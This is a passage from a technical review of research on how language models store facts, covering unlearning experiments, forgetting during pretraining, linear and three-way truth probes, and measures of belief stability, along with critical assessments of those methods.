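Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the targets with ordinary training on the rest, was more selective with finetuned facts. AlphaEdit did better with pretrained facts, because it damaged nearly everything else in the finetuned set. The two sets were not matched, since the pretrained targets were 40 real-world facts and the finetuned targets were 20 facts about invented contracts. The contract facts share a format, which may make them hard to separate from one another.

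On balance, pretrained facts seem harder to remove with ordinary unlearning than finetuned facts. But the difference can't be attributed to frequency alone, because finetuned facts are also learned later, often fictitious, and less connected to the model's other knowledge.

### How facts fade during pretraining

A model can also lose a fact without anyone trying to remove it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of partly trained OLMo models and inserted 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They inserted each passage either once or ten times at intervals of 100 training steps, repeating it exactly or rewording it each time. Throughout, they tracked the probability the model assigned to phrases that completed sentences about the passages.

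Each exposure raised the probability at once, and it then fell as the model trained on other text. To measure the loss, Chang and colleagues calculated R, the share of the total gain that remained t steps after its peak following the last exposure. R fell in proportion to the logarithm of t:

change in R ≈ −a × log(t₂ / t₁).

The model therefore lost as much of the gain between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The rate of forgetting, the constant a, was 0.25 for exact repeats and 0.21 for reworded ones in OLMo-7B after 500 billion tokens of pretraining, when the test used a sentence from the original passage. Exact repeats gave a bigger boost at first, but the gains from both kinds of repetition were similar by the end of the experiment.

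Varying the wording did not always slow forgetting. After 1.5 trillion tokens, the model forgot facts equally fast after reworded and exact repeats when the test sentence was reworded. When the test required combining several sentences, it forgot faster after reworded repeats (a rate of 0.19, compared with 0.16 for exact repeats). Both conditions used the same number of exposures, so this is one of the few experiments that separate variety from frequency, and it suggests that variety has a modest effect on how long a fact lasts. However, it measured how fast facts faded during unrelated training, not how well they resisted a method that targets them.

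Chang and colleagues use the fading to explain why models never learn some rare facts. If the gain from one exposure disappears before the next exposure, further training at that spacing will not make the model state the fact. A common fact appears again while most of the earlier gain remains, so the gains accumulate.

The toy model leaves out recency. At any point in pretraining, a model has probably trained on a common fact more recently than on a rare one, so the common fact has had less time to fade. This could explain some of the common fact's apparent firmness, but it can't explain all of it, because finetuned facts are the most recent of all and yet seem easier to remove.

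### Frequency, wording and connections

Frequency may also change how a model represents facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation they looked for one linear formula, Ws + b, that turns the hidden state s for any subject into the hidden state from which the model predicts the answer. A good formula lets a researcher edit the hidden state for Miles Davis so that the model gives his instrument as the guitar instead of the trumpet. The success rate of these edits correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often a relation's subjects and answers occurred together in the training text. In OLMo-7B the formula worked reliably once a relation's subjects and answers had occurred together more than about 1,000 times on average,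 whether the model reached that count early or late in training.

Merullo and colleagues didn't try to remove any facts, so their threshold doesn't show when a fact becomes firm. It also applies to the average for a relation, not to each fact. Even the rare group of capitals in Krishnan and colleagues' study was far above the threshold, yet they found that OLMo-7B lost those capitals more easily than the common ones. Something more than a shared formula probably makes common capitals harder to remove.

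Removing one fact could also weaken others that share its formula. According to *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearns "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly, judging by how closely the weight changes for the two facts point in the same direction. The facts are logically unrelated, so a person who gave up one would have no reason to doubt the other, but in a model they depend on some of the same weights. A fact's connections in the weights can therefore differ from its centrality among beliefs.

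Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, varied the wording and the connections. They finetuned open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on facts about invented people, then trained the models to unlearn some of them. Each fact appeared in a single sentence in one condition and in three wordings in another. Their main measure compares how fast the model loses the target facts with how fast it loses the others. A score of 0.5 means that it loses both at the same rate, and higher scores mean more selective removal.

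Training on varied wordings did not seem to make facts firmer, judging by how hard they were to remove. In 44 of 48 comparisons, removal was at least as selective for reworded facts as for facts trained in one wording, even though the models had learned the reworded facts better. With Llama2-7B, for example, the average probability of the right answer in a new wording was 0.68 after training on three wordings and 0.47 after training on one.

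This result is compatible with the experiment with biographies, because Krishnan and colleagues compared frequent and rare facts inside the same model, whereas Wu and colleagues compared whole models in which every fact had received the same treatment. A varied fact might still be harder to remove than an unvaried one if both were in the same model. But the result does count against the idea that varied wording by itself makes a fact hard to isolate.

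Connections between facts in the training text had a clearer effect. Wu and colleagues also combined the facts about each person into connected passages, where one sentence might give a man's job and the names of his wife and children. Attempts to remove some of these facts and keep the others largely failed, with most selectivity values close to 0.5. Selectivity improved in every comparison when the researchers unlearned everything about a person at once. It also improved, by 0.09 to 0.14, when they replaced the connected passages with strings of separate sentences. The facts were grouped the same way in both versions, so the connections themselves must have made removal harder.

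A different kind of data gives some support for this. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) proposes that a subject's attributes are harder to remove from a model than its name because they are spread over many kinds of relation. It also finds that the type of word matters, since names are usually proper nouns and attributes often are not, so the spread across relations may explain only part of the gap.

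*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025), however, argues that unusual training examples should be harder to unlearn than typical ones, which seems to suggest that facts seen less often are harder to remove. The argument relies on a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model gets an example right after training on all the data, minus the probability when that example is left out. Unusual examples tend to have high scores, and models learn them late and after more updates.

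Much of the conflict is only apparent, because the two sides try to remove different things. If one of the millions of passages that link Paris and France is removed, the model will still name Paris as the capital. That passage has a memorisation score near 0, and a model can "unlearn" it without changing at all. Krishnan and colleagues tried to remove the fact itself, which all the other passages support. An example can therefore be easy to unlearn even though the fact it states is very hard to remove.

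Researchers may be able to find differences in resistance to unlearning without knowing the training text. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) sorts items by their circuits, the parts of the network that produce the answers. Unlearning scored 2.4 to 3.7 points higher on items the method rated easy than on the usual selection, and the easy items had no topic or vocabulary in common. This suggests that resistance depends partly on how a model stores an item, but it does not show whether frequency determines how the item is stored.

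Compressing a model, either by deleting some of its weights (pruning) or by storing them less precisely (quantisation), would be a useful check because it doesn't target any particular fact. If compression removed rare facts first, their weakness could not be a side effect of how unlearning methods work. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) mention compression as a possible use of their system for generating artificial training data, but their experiments concern editing.

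The same system could help to separate the effect of how facts are connected from the effect of how often the model sees them. Iofinova and Alistarh trained a model with 31 million parameters on facts made up entirely of artificial tokens, which let them control how the facts were related. The facts were independent in some versions, while in others one fact about a subject determined another, or the answer to one question was the subject of the next. They found it hard to make the model forget a whole relation without severely damaging the rest of its knowledge.

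There is good evidence that repetition makes facts harder to remove, but it comes from models of at most 7 billion parameters and from experiments in which repetition and variety increased together. There is less evidence on connections between facts, and most of it concerns facts that share a passage. It remains unclear whether a claim that many texts presuppose but few state, like one of Wittgenstein's hinges, would be hard to remove.

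## Reading truth judgments from hidden states

Unlearning experiments change a model's weights to see which facts survive. Researchers can also leave the weights unchanged and use a probe to look for signs of truth in the model's hidden states, rather than relying on its replies. This works fairly well for simple facts. It is harder to show that the probe has found the model's own judgment, and harder still to use the probe to show that one belief is firmer than another.

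### How a linear truth probe works

The researcher starts with a few thousand statements whose truth she can look up, such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia" and "The city of Riga is in Estonia". She runs each one through the model and records the hidden state at one layer, usually for the last token. A linear probe combines the numbers in this hidden state, often several thousand of them, into one score:

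g(h) = h · θ + β.

Here h is the hidden state, θ is a list of numbers of the same length that the probe learns, and β is a constant. To get h · θ, the probe multiplies each number in h by the matching number in θ and adds up the results. A score above 0 counts as "true" and a score below 0 as "false". Because θ defines a direction in the space of possible hidden states, researchers call it a truth direction.

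A mean-difference probe computes θ by subtracting the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of (2, 0) for true statements and (−2, 0) for false ones. Then θ is (4, 0), and a β of 0 puts the boundary halfway between the averages. A new statement with the hidden state (1, 3) scores 4 and is classified as true. A support vector machine, another common kind of probe, uses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups.

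The researcher then tests the probe on statements she left out of training, repeats the procedure for other layers and keeps the layer where the probe works best. A good result shows that the hidden states contain something that separates the true statements from the false ones in her collection, but that something may not be truth.

### Objections and standards

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that probes that did well on plain statements could do badly on negated ones. They also objected that truth coincides with other properties in the training statements. For example, "Riga is in Latvia" is true, widely accepted and easy to check online, and the labels alone don't determine which of these properties a probe learns. This objection is especially serious for research on firmness, because a probe that has learned to detect how common a claim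 is will give familiar facts high scores whether or not the model holds them more firmly.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the same two philosophers set out four standards for deciding whether a pattern in the hidden states represents belief. The pattern should be accurate on subjects the model has had a chance to learn about. It should be coherent, so that strong support for a claim goes with weak support for its negation. It should be uniform, so that the same pattern works for geography, medicine and other subjects. Finally, the model should use the pattern in producing its answers.

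It matters whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of tracks in the snow, from which a person can learn about the local wildlife even though the snow doesn't know anything. Similarly, a probe might extract information from hidden states that plays no part in the model's answers.

### Why "neither" matters

A probe with only two possible answers must label every statement true or false, even when the model has learned nothing about the subject. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false. A model that never encountered the name Bissau in training has no grounds for judging the statement either way, so a probe that labels it false is correct about geography but does not reflect what the model knows.

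They therefore use three classes. A model treats a statement as true if its knowledge supports the statement at or above a threshold ζ, and as false if its knowledge supports the negation at or above a threshold ξ. If neither threshold is met, the model treats the statement as neither true nor false. With both thresholds at 0.8, a statement with support of 0.5, whose negation has support of 0.3, belongs to the third class.

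Without that class, a weak belief and a missing belief can look the same. In the example with two numbers, suppose statements about unknown places have an average hidden state of (0, 2). The probe gives this average a score of 0, exactly on the boundary, so slight differences will push individual statements to one side or the other. A claim might also score close to 0 because the model has learned conflicting information about it, or because the probe can't classify claims of that kind.

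The probe that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built to deal with this is called sAwMIL, short for "sparse-aware multiple-instance learning". It also uses more than the last token. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", there is nothing true or false until "Latvia", and the model may not carry the signal forward to the full stop. The method therefore groups the hidden states of all the tokens in a statement into a "bag". To learn what marks a true statement, it goes through three stages:

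1. A support vector machine learns to separate whole bags, on the assumption that every true statement has at least one token that signals truth and that other statements have none.
2. The method takes the highest-scoring tokens from the true statements and labels them positive if they belong to the part that completes the claim ("Latvia"). All other tokens become negative.
3. An ordinary support vector machine learns from these labelled tokens.

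Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train one probe of this kind for true statements, one for false statements and one for neither. To get probabilities, they rescale the three scores, raise e to the power of each, and divide each result by the sum of all three results. Rescaled scores of 2 for true, 0 for false and 1 for neither would become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

Conformal prediction is a further step that uses a separate set of labelled statements to turn scores into a list of possible labels. The researcher chooses how often the list must contain the correct label, such as at least 90% of the time. The verdict is confident if the list has one label and uncertain if it has several. However, the researcher also supplies the labels that count as correct. If a model has learned the wrong use for a drug from its training text, the guarantee applies to what the medical database records, not to what the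 model has learned.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad created statements that are neither true nor false by generating names that don't exist in reality or fiction, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The city collection contained about 2,770 true, 2,730 false and 1,750 invented statements, roughly half of them negated.

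### How well the three-way probe meets the standards

On the subjects they had been trained on, the three-way probes were clearly more accurate than the two-way probes, which often confidently classified invented statements as true or false. Some of this advantage comes from the design of the comparison, because the two-way probes were trained only on true and false statements. Asking the models directly was also unreliable. When given a multiple-choice question, they tended to choose one answer too often. Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, for example, chose "false" far too often.

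Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad checked for uniformity by training each probe on one subject and testing it on the others. The two-way probes transferred poorly, while sAwMIL transferred best. This suggests that models have a truth signal at least partly shared between subjects. But every statement in the experiment relates two terms in a fixed template, so statements about cities differ little in form from statements about medicines. A probe that transfers between them might still fail on disputed claims, on statements that combine several facts, or in a long conversation.

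The earlier coherence check by Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad is encouraging, because they had to adjust a probe's probabilities only slightly to make them coherent for pairs of claims.

The test of use involves changing the hidden state directly. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave a model the start of a statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and shifted its last hidden state along the truth direction or the opposite way. They then measured how the log-probability of the correct continuation changed, compared with that of a random continuation of the same length. Suppose a forward shift changes the two by +0.5 and +0.2, and a backward shift by −0.4 and −0.1. The effect specific to the correct answer is then

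(0.5 − 0.2) − (−0.4 − (−0.1)) = 0.6.

The subtraction removes any change that affects all continuations alike. In units of the remaining variation, the pooled effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL, 0.16 for the mean-difference probe, and 0.41 for TTPD, a probe that separates truth from whether a sentence is negated. These figures ignore the sign of the effect, so they show that the direction matters specifically for correct answers, but not that a shift towards "true" always makes those answers more likely. TTPD's direction affected the models' answers almost as much as sAwMIL's but didn't transfer well between subjects, so it met the standard of use but fell short on uniformity.

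Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for truth and falsehood are not exact opposites. They used a measure called effective rank, which is 1 when two directions lie on one line and 2 when they are at right angles and of equal length. With sAwMIL, the average was 1.93. So when a probe stops classifying a statement as true, that doesn't mean the model has come to treat it as false.

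The third class, "neither", needs more evidence. All the statements used to train the probe on this class contain made-up names, so the probe may have learned to recognise strange names rather than a lack of knowledge. The made-up names imitate the letter patterns of real ones, which makes this less likely, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that more natural examples are needed, such as a real town that does not appear in the model's training data.

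### Relabelling invented statements as true

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) uses sAwMIL to study stability. Its framework, P-StaT, tests what happens to a model's apparent beliefs when statements that are neither true nor false start to count as true. The current version covers 21 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and the same three subjects.

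The relabeled statements are of two main kinds. Fictional statements come from books, films and games, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and many of them probably appeared in a model's training data. Invented statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", use generated names that almost certainly did not. There are two sets of invented statements, one with names that imitate the letter patterns of real names and one with names that imitate those of fictional names, which helps to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of odd spelling.

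For the baseline, the researchers train a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then move one group, such as the invented statements, to the "true" side and train a new probe on the same hidden states. Both probes classify the same true statements, which neither has seen in training. The retraction rate is

retraction rate = (statements classified as true before but not after) / (statements classified as true before).

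If the first probe classifies 500 statements as true and the second no longer classifies 20 of them as true, the rate is 0.04.

The two-number example shows how a retraction can happen. Suppose there are equal numbers of true, false and invented statements, with average hidden states of (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 2). In the baseline, the false and invented statements together have an average of (−1, 1). For a hidden state (x, y), the mean-difference probe gives a score of

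3x − y − 1.

When the invented statements move to the true side, that side's average becomes (1, 1) and the score becomes

3x + y + 1.

The score of a true statement with the hidden state (0, −2) now drops from 1 to −1, which counts as a retraction, even though nothing in the model has changed, including that hidden state.

As a control with no meaning, the researchers generated random vectors with the same averages and spread as real hidden states and relabelled them as true. The table shows the share of baseline beliefs that each relabelling removed, with their counts pooled over the 21 models.

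| Relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, patterned on real names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Invented, patterned on fictional names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| All fictional statements | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Fictional statements true in their story | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Random vectors | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

The median rates across models were similarly low, below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for words. Familiarity explains little of this pattern. Invented statements removed more beliefs than fictional ones did for medicines, but fewer for cities, and the difference was small for words. Random vectors removed about as many beliefs as invented statements for medicines and words, and about twice as many for cities. Much of the instability may therefore come from retraining a probe with different labels, whatever the relabelled items mean.

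The number of relabelled items also varied. The city data contained 1,752 invented statements of the first kind and 700 fictional ones. The larger group caused fewer retractions, though one would expect it to move the boundary more.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues also measured how familiar the statements were by the average probability each model gave to the tokens naming the place, disease or category at the end. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average in the city data was 0.182 for fictional statements and 0.021 for invented ones. In the medical data, the averages were much closer, at 0.064 and 0.034. If familiarity determined how much a relabelled statement disturbed the probe, the difference in retractions should be clearest for cities, but there it was reversed. The measure is imperfect because some fictional cities are set in real places. A model can give "Rhode Island" a high probability without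 having learned that the fictional town of Quahog is there.

The effect was much larger when the researchers repeated the experiment on the same models with a mean-difference probe. Random vectors removed 40% of its baseline beliefs about cities, 54% about medicines and 79% about words. The researchers attribute this to the probe's reliance on averages, not to instability in the models. Their explanation is convincing, but it leaves open how much of the smaller effect with sAwMIL also comes from the probe.

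The published figures have also changed a great deal. In an earlier version of the paper, relabelling invented statements led to the retraction of 32.7% of all true statements about words, while the comparable figures are now 4.1% and 4.7%. The earlier text claimed that familiarity "governs" stability, but the current title says only that the two are associated.

### The matching prompt test

Dies, Maynard and colleagues also put the relabelled statements into the prompt. They place 100 invented or fictional statements before a question asking whether a further statement is true, false, or neither. The model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. The researchers count retractions by comparing its answers with and without the 100 statements.

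Retractions were far more common in this test. With invented statements, the median model retracted about half of its correct "true" answers in two of the three subjects. Fictional statements generally caused fewer retractions. The control used 100 true statements from the other two subjects to test the effect of a long, irrelevant list. In many models, invented statements caused more retractions than the other lists, including the control. The order of the conditions also stayed much the same with lists of 20 or 50 statements, and when the baseline prompt contained true statements instead of nothing. This is better evidence than the probe results that invented statements are especially disruptive.

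Still, the rates depend on a weak baseline. In the earlier version's counts, the models chose "true" without any list for only 61% of the true statements about cities, 41% of those about medicines and 40% of those about words. In the current version, the baseline probe classified 94%, 89% and 82% as true. The prompt test therefore covers fewer beliefs than the probe does. It also relies on multiple-choice answers, in which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found strong biases towards one option.

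The baseline can change which subject seems least stable. The earlier version reported retractions as a share of all true statements, which put cities highest (36%), followed by medicines (27%) and words (21%). Dividing the same counts by the number of true statements that models had first called true puts medicines highest (66%), followed by cities (59%) and words (53%).

The scoring also counts two different changes as retractions. A model may switch from "true" to "false", which contradicts its earlier answer, or it may switch to "neither true nor false", which may have been influenced by a list of 100 statements for which "neither" is the right answer.

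The two tests change different things, so the gap between them does not establish that a model's internal judgments are stable while its answers are not. Retraining the probe leaves every hidden state as it was, whereas a list in the prompt can alter the hidden states of the text after it. To compare judgments with answers, researchers could train one probe and apply it unchanged to the same statements with and without the list. If the answers changed but the probe's classifications did not, that would suggest that the list mainly affects how the model answers. If the classifications changed too, the list would seem to affect the internal signal itself.

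### Are beliefs about obscure facts less stable?

P-StaT varies the familiarity of the statements that disturb a belief, not the familiarity of the belief itself. For example, "The city of Surat is located in India" is equally familiar to a model whether the researchers relabel invented cities or fictional ones. If relabeling the invented cities causes more retractions, then unfamiliar statements are more disruptive, but this doesn't show that unfamiliar facts are easier to dislodge.

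Comparing the three subjects doesn't answer that question either. The probe lost more beliefs about words than about cities, which could be because the locations of cities may well be more common in training text. But it could also be because word meanings are vaguer than locations. For example, people could disagree about whether a violin is "a type of string".

The researchers examined which beliefs were lost only in an exploratory analysis. They grouped retracted statements with similar hidden states and paired them with nearby statements that had not been retracted. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial language model, to describe what distinguished the two, and merged similar descriptions by hand. Rare or archaic words, such as "nard" and "rooftree", were a theme in 19 of the 21 models, technical terms in 18, rare medical conditions in 8, and unfamiliar places, such as Reggane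 in Algeria, in 6.

This is weak support for the idea that models hold obscure facts less firmly. The instructions told Claude to look for rarity, familiarity, technicality and ambiguity, and identified which statements had been retracted, so Claude almost certainly recognized the hypothesis. Other themes had little to do with obscurity. Nearly correct medical treatments appeared in 12 models and ambiguous city names in 7, including Lima, which is a city in Ohio as well as the capital of Peru. A model may retract a claim about such a city because the wording is unclear, even when the fact is well known.

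The familiarity score that Dies, Maynard and colleagues calculate would allow a more direct test. Researchers could use it to sort the true statements in one subject, match common and obscure statements for clarity and baseline probability, and compare how many of each kind a model retracts under the same list of invented statements.

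## Measuring a belief's stability against the model's other beliefs

A belief can be fragile because the model has not ruled out a rival claim. For example, a model may place Oslo in Norway but also treat Sweden as a plausible location. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad designed a score called graded belief stability to detect this kind of fragility. It counts how many of the model's other claims a belief can coexist with. The score adapts Leitgeb's condition that a belief must stay probable given any claim that the agent doesn't disbelieve. P-StaT, an earlier method by Dies, Maynard and colleagues, instead compares a model's beliefs before and after a perturbation.

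The score distinguishes between beliefs in ways that belief probability does not. It is less clear that these differences have much to do with rival claims.

### From sorted statements to a score

Dies and colleagues apply the three-way probe of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad to statements kept out of its training, and sort them by their most probable class. Statements classed as "true" form the model's belief set, and the model is undecided about those classed as "neither". Together, these two groups are the claims that the model doesn't disbelieve. Dies and colleagues leave the remaining statements, classed as "false", out of the rest of the analysis.

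With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the probe sorted 1,855 statements about cities into 629 beliefs, 584 undecided statements and 642 disbeliefs. Pairing each belief with 1,212 other claims gave 762,348 pairs for one model and one subject.

The belief threshold, t, is the lowest probability of "true" that the probe gave to any statement in the belief set. The stability of a belief P is then

γ(P) = (number of other claims x, not disbelieved, for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of other claims not disbelieved).

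Suppose the weakest belief in the set has a probability of 0.60, which sets the threshold t, and there are four other claims. If the probability of P given each of them is 0.91, 0.84, 0.47 and 0.88, P stays above t in three of the four cases and scores 0.75. P fails Leitgeb's condition, which allows no exceptions. A belief that fell below t in all four cases would also fail the condition, but its graded score would be 0.

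The threshold depends on a single statement, the belief to which the probe gave the lowest probability. If that probability had been 0.45 instead of 0.60, P would have passed all four tests and scored 1, although nothing about P had changed. This makes the measure volatile, because the threshold is the lowest of about 600 values. A statement can also enter the belief set with a probability only slightly above one third, because "true" only has to be more probable than each of the two other classes. The thresholds ranged from 0.357 to 0.557, and in 20 of the 36 combinations of model and subject they were below ½, the lowest value that Leitgeb allows.

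Dies and colleagues argue that this choice ties the threshold to each model's own boundary between belief and non-belief, whereas a fixed cutoff would be arbitrary. That is reasonable, but they report no results with other thresholds, such as the probability that 95% of beliefs exceed. Because all of a model's beliefs about one subject share a threshold, a different choice would probably change the size of the scores more than their order.

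### Probing "Given x, P"

To estimate the probability of P given x, Dies and colleagues put the two claims into one sentence, such as "Given the city of Surat is located in India, the city of Riga is located in Latvia." They run the sentence through the model and apply a second three-way probe, which they trained on sentences of this form. The probability this probe assigns to "true" is their estimate of Pr(P | x).

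Training the second probe requires a label for every sentence. The labels come from a truth table that the logician William Cooper proposed in 1968:

| | P true | P neither | P false |
|---|---|---|---|
| x true | true | neither | false |
| x neither | true | neither | false |
| x false | neither | neither | neither |

Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2022), in *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals*, explain the idea behind the table. Someone who says "if it rains, the match will be cancelled" makes a claim about the match only for the case where it rains. If it stays dry, the sentence is neither true nor false. The main alternative, which goes back to Bruno de Finetti, differs in the middle row, where every entry is "neither". Dies and colleagues prefer Cooper's version because many of their tests use an undecided x, and de Finetti's table would label all those sentences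 "neither" whatever P was. They made 6,750 sentences for training and 2,250 for calibration, which turns the probe's raw scores into probabilities. Both sets contained equal numbers of all nine combinations.

The labels in the table don't depend on whether x is evidence about P. In both "Given Oslo is in Sweden, Oslo is in Norway" and "Given Oslo is in Sweden, Riga is in Latvia", x is false and P is true, so both get the label "neither", even though x contradicts P only in the first. The labels therefore don't train the probe to distinguish a claim that contradicts P from one that is irrelevant to it.

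The score only uses claims that the model does not disbelieve, so if the first probe sorts the statements correctly, every x is either true or neither. In those two rows of the table, the whole sentence has the same label as P. A second probe that had learned its labels perfectly would therefore give every true belief a score of 1 and every false one a score of 0, and the score would measure accuracy instead of stability. Intermediate scores occur because the second probe predicts its labels imperfectly or because the first probe classified some false statements as neither.

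The scores are still meaningful. If the probe correctly classifies P as true when P stands alone but often fails to when another sentence comes first, the model's signal that P is true may be faint or easy to disturb. This would be a different kind of fragility from having a plausible rival. Restricting the analysis to true beliefs would show how much of the variation comes from statements that the model or the probe got wrong.

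### Mostly irrelevant company

Every claim x has the same weight in the score, and hardly any of them bear on P. The city collection contains 5,500 statements about 1,400 real cities, or about four per city: one correct and one incorrect location, each stated with and without "not". A belief about Riga is therefore scored against 1,200 or so claims, of which at most about three are about Riga. If all three pushed the belief below the threshold, its score would fall by only 0.0025. Dies and colleagues use the case of Oslo and Sweden to motivate the score, but such a case would barely change it.

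An ideal reasoner would ignore the irrelevant companions, so every belief would score close to 1, but they do affect truth probes. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put different premises before a hypothesis and recorded how far the probe's probability for the hypothesis moved. They tested a common type of linear probe on Llama 2 7B with school science questions. When they trained the probe without premises, an unrelated premise moved the probability on average 0.90 times as much as the relevant one. When they trained it on examples with relevant premises, the figure fell to 0.58. These numbers may not carry over, because they studied only models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are now old, and worded their prompts differently. But the results suggest that the choice of training pairs matters, and Dies and colleagues balanced theirs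 by truth value, not by relevance.

Schouten and colleagues also found that models represent some connections between claims. When the researchers shifted the hidden states of a premise toward "false", the probability of a hypothesis that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points. A stability score that used only relevant claims, or gave them more weight, might therefore detect these connections.

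Research on how people understand "if" gives similar reason for caution. According to Égré and colleagues, the rule that the probability of "if x, then P" equals the probability of P given x fits people's judgments well when x is relevant to P. The evidence is more complicated when x is not relevant, and Surat's location has almost no relevance to Riga's. Dies and colleagues accept that weights other than equal ones would define related but distinct kinds of stability, and they leave open which kind best predicts behaviour.

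### What to do with "neither"

The result also depends on how we treat the probability that the second probe gives to "neither". Suppose it gives "Given x, P" a probability of 0.55 for true, 0.05 for false and 0.40 for neither. Égré and colleagues define the probability of a conditional as the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is either true or false, which here is 0.55/0.60, or about 0.92. Dies and colleagues use the raw 0.55. With a threshold of 0.60, P passes on the first definition but fails on the second. Dies and colleagues prefer the raw figure because the threshold is on the same scale, and because a belief that moves from "true" to "neither" has weakened even if there is no evidence that it is false.

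To see how much depends on this, they built a second estimator. It uses sentences of the form "x and P", a probe with one class for each of the nine combinations of truth values, and the definition that leaves out "neither". Almost all its scores were close to 1, and the differences between subjects shrank. But the two estimators ranked a model's beliefs similarly by stability, with a median correlation between rankings of 0.78 for cities, 0.81 for medicines and 0.71 for words, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

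The second estimator also has a weakness. When Dies and colleagues reordered the sentences to "P and x", which is logically equivalent, both the probabilities and the stability scores changed. They attribute this to the hidden states' dependence on word order rather than to the model's beliefs. "Given x, P" may have the same problem, because it also uses one particular wording.

The results also depend on the probe. A support vector machine that reads only the last token gave much the same results as the main probe, but a mean-difference probe gave weaker differences between subjects and less coherent probabilities. Dies and colleagues argue that the mean-difference method was designed for two classes and is poorly suited to dividing probability among three. They conclude that the ranking of beliefs is more reproducible than the scores, and the evidence supports this. A score such as 0.88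 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which probe and estimator produced it.

### Whether the probabilities fit together

The first probe measures P and x separately and the second measures "Given x, P", so nothing guarantees that the three results are compatible. By Cooper's table, they have to meet four conditions:

1. "Given x, P" is no more likely to be true than P is.
2. It is no more likely to be false than P is.
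3. It is at least as likely to be neither as x is to be false.
4. Its probability of being neither is at most the probability that P is neither plus the probability that x is false.

Dies and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary for any one pair of claims. Here is a case that breaks one of them:

| | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
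| x | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Given x, P | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The sentence has a 0.08 probability of being false, but P's is only 0.04, which violates the second condition. The smallest repair moves both figures to 0.06 and shifts the other four numbers in those two rows by 0.01 each. Dies and colleagues measure the size of the repair by squaring the nine changes (three are zero here), averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives about 0.012.

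In every model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent, meaning they met all four conditions. The typical repair was still small, with a median across models of 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words. The second and fourth conditions failed most often. Beliefs usually have very low probabilities of being false or neither, so a slight increase in either is enough to break a condition.

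The averaging makes the discrepancies look smaller than they are. For a violation like the one in the example, a repair of 0.062 would mean the two probabilities of "false" were about 0.21 apart, and each would have to move by about 0.11. Dies and colleagues also caution that even a small repair could change a stability score, because it might move many conditional probabilities across the threshold.

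If the probabilities were coherent, the first condition would prevent any x from raising the measured support for P, even if x were excellent evidence for it. The belief that sets the threshold would then always score 0, since its conditional probability could not exceed t, and a small drop would bring beliefs slightly above it down to the threshold. The measured values satisfied this condition in at least 86% of pairs in every model and subject, so some of the relationship between belief probability and stability comes from how the score is calculated.

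### What the score adds to belief probability

Dies and colleagues tested 12 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, released between February 2024 and March 2025. For each model and subject, they fitted a smooth curve that predicts a belief's stability from its probability, then checked its predictions on beliefs they had not used to fit it. The curves explained a median of 46% of the variation in stability for cities, 39% for medicines and 47% for words. More flexible curves did no better, so the unexplained variation is not due to the curves being too simple.

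The researchers tested whether the remaining variation in stability was noise. They calculated how much more or less stable each belief was than its probability predicted, and compared these differences between models. Differences caused by noise within each model should not correlate between models. The correlation was positive for 99% of the pairs of models, with medians of 0.23 for cities, 0.30 for medicines and 0.31 for words. When they shuffled the differences among the statements 1,000 times, the median correlation was never as high.

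The same beliefs tend to be unusually stable or unusually fragile across different models, though the agreement is modest. The models may have learned from similar text and ended up with similar weak spots. Some statements may also be awkwardly worded, or contain rare words that a model splits into many tokens, which would make them hard for any probe to classify when they come after another sentence. Or the belief sets of several models may include the same false statements, which tend to get low scores because of the training labels. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate properties of the models from properties of the measurement, because they used the same statements and the same kind of probe throughout. Repeating the analysis with reworded statements would be a good first step toward separating them.

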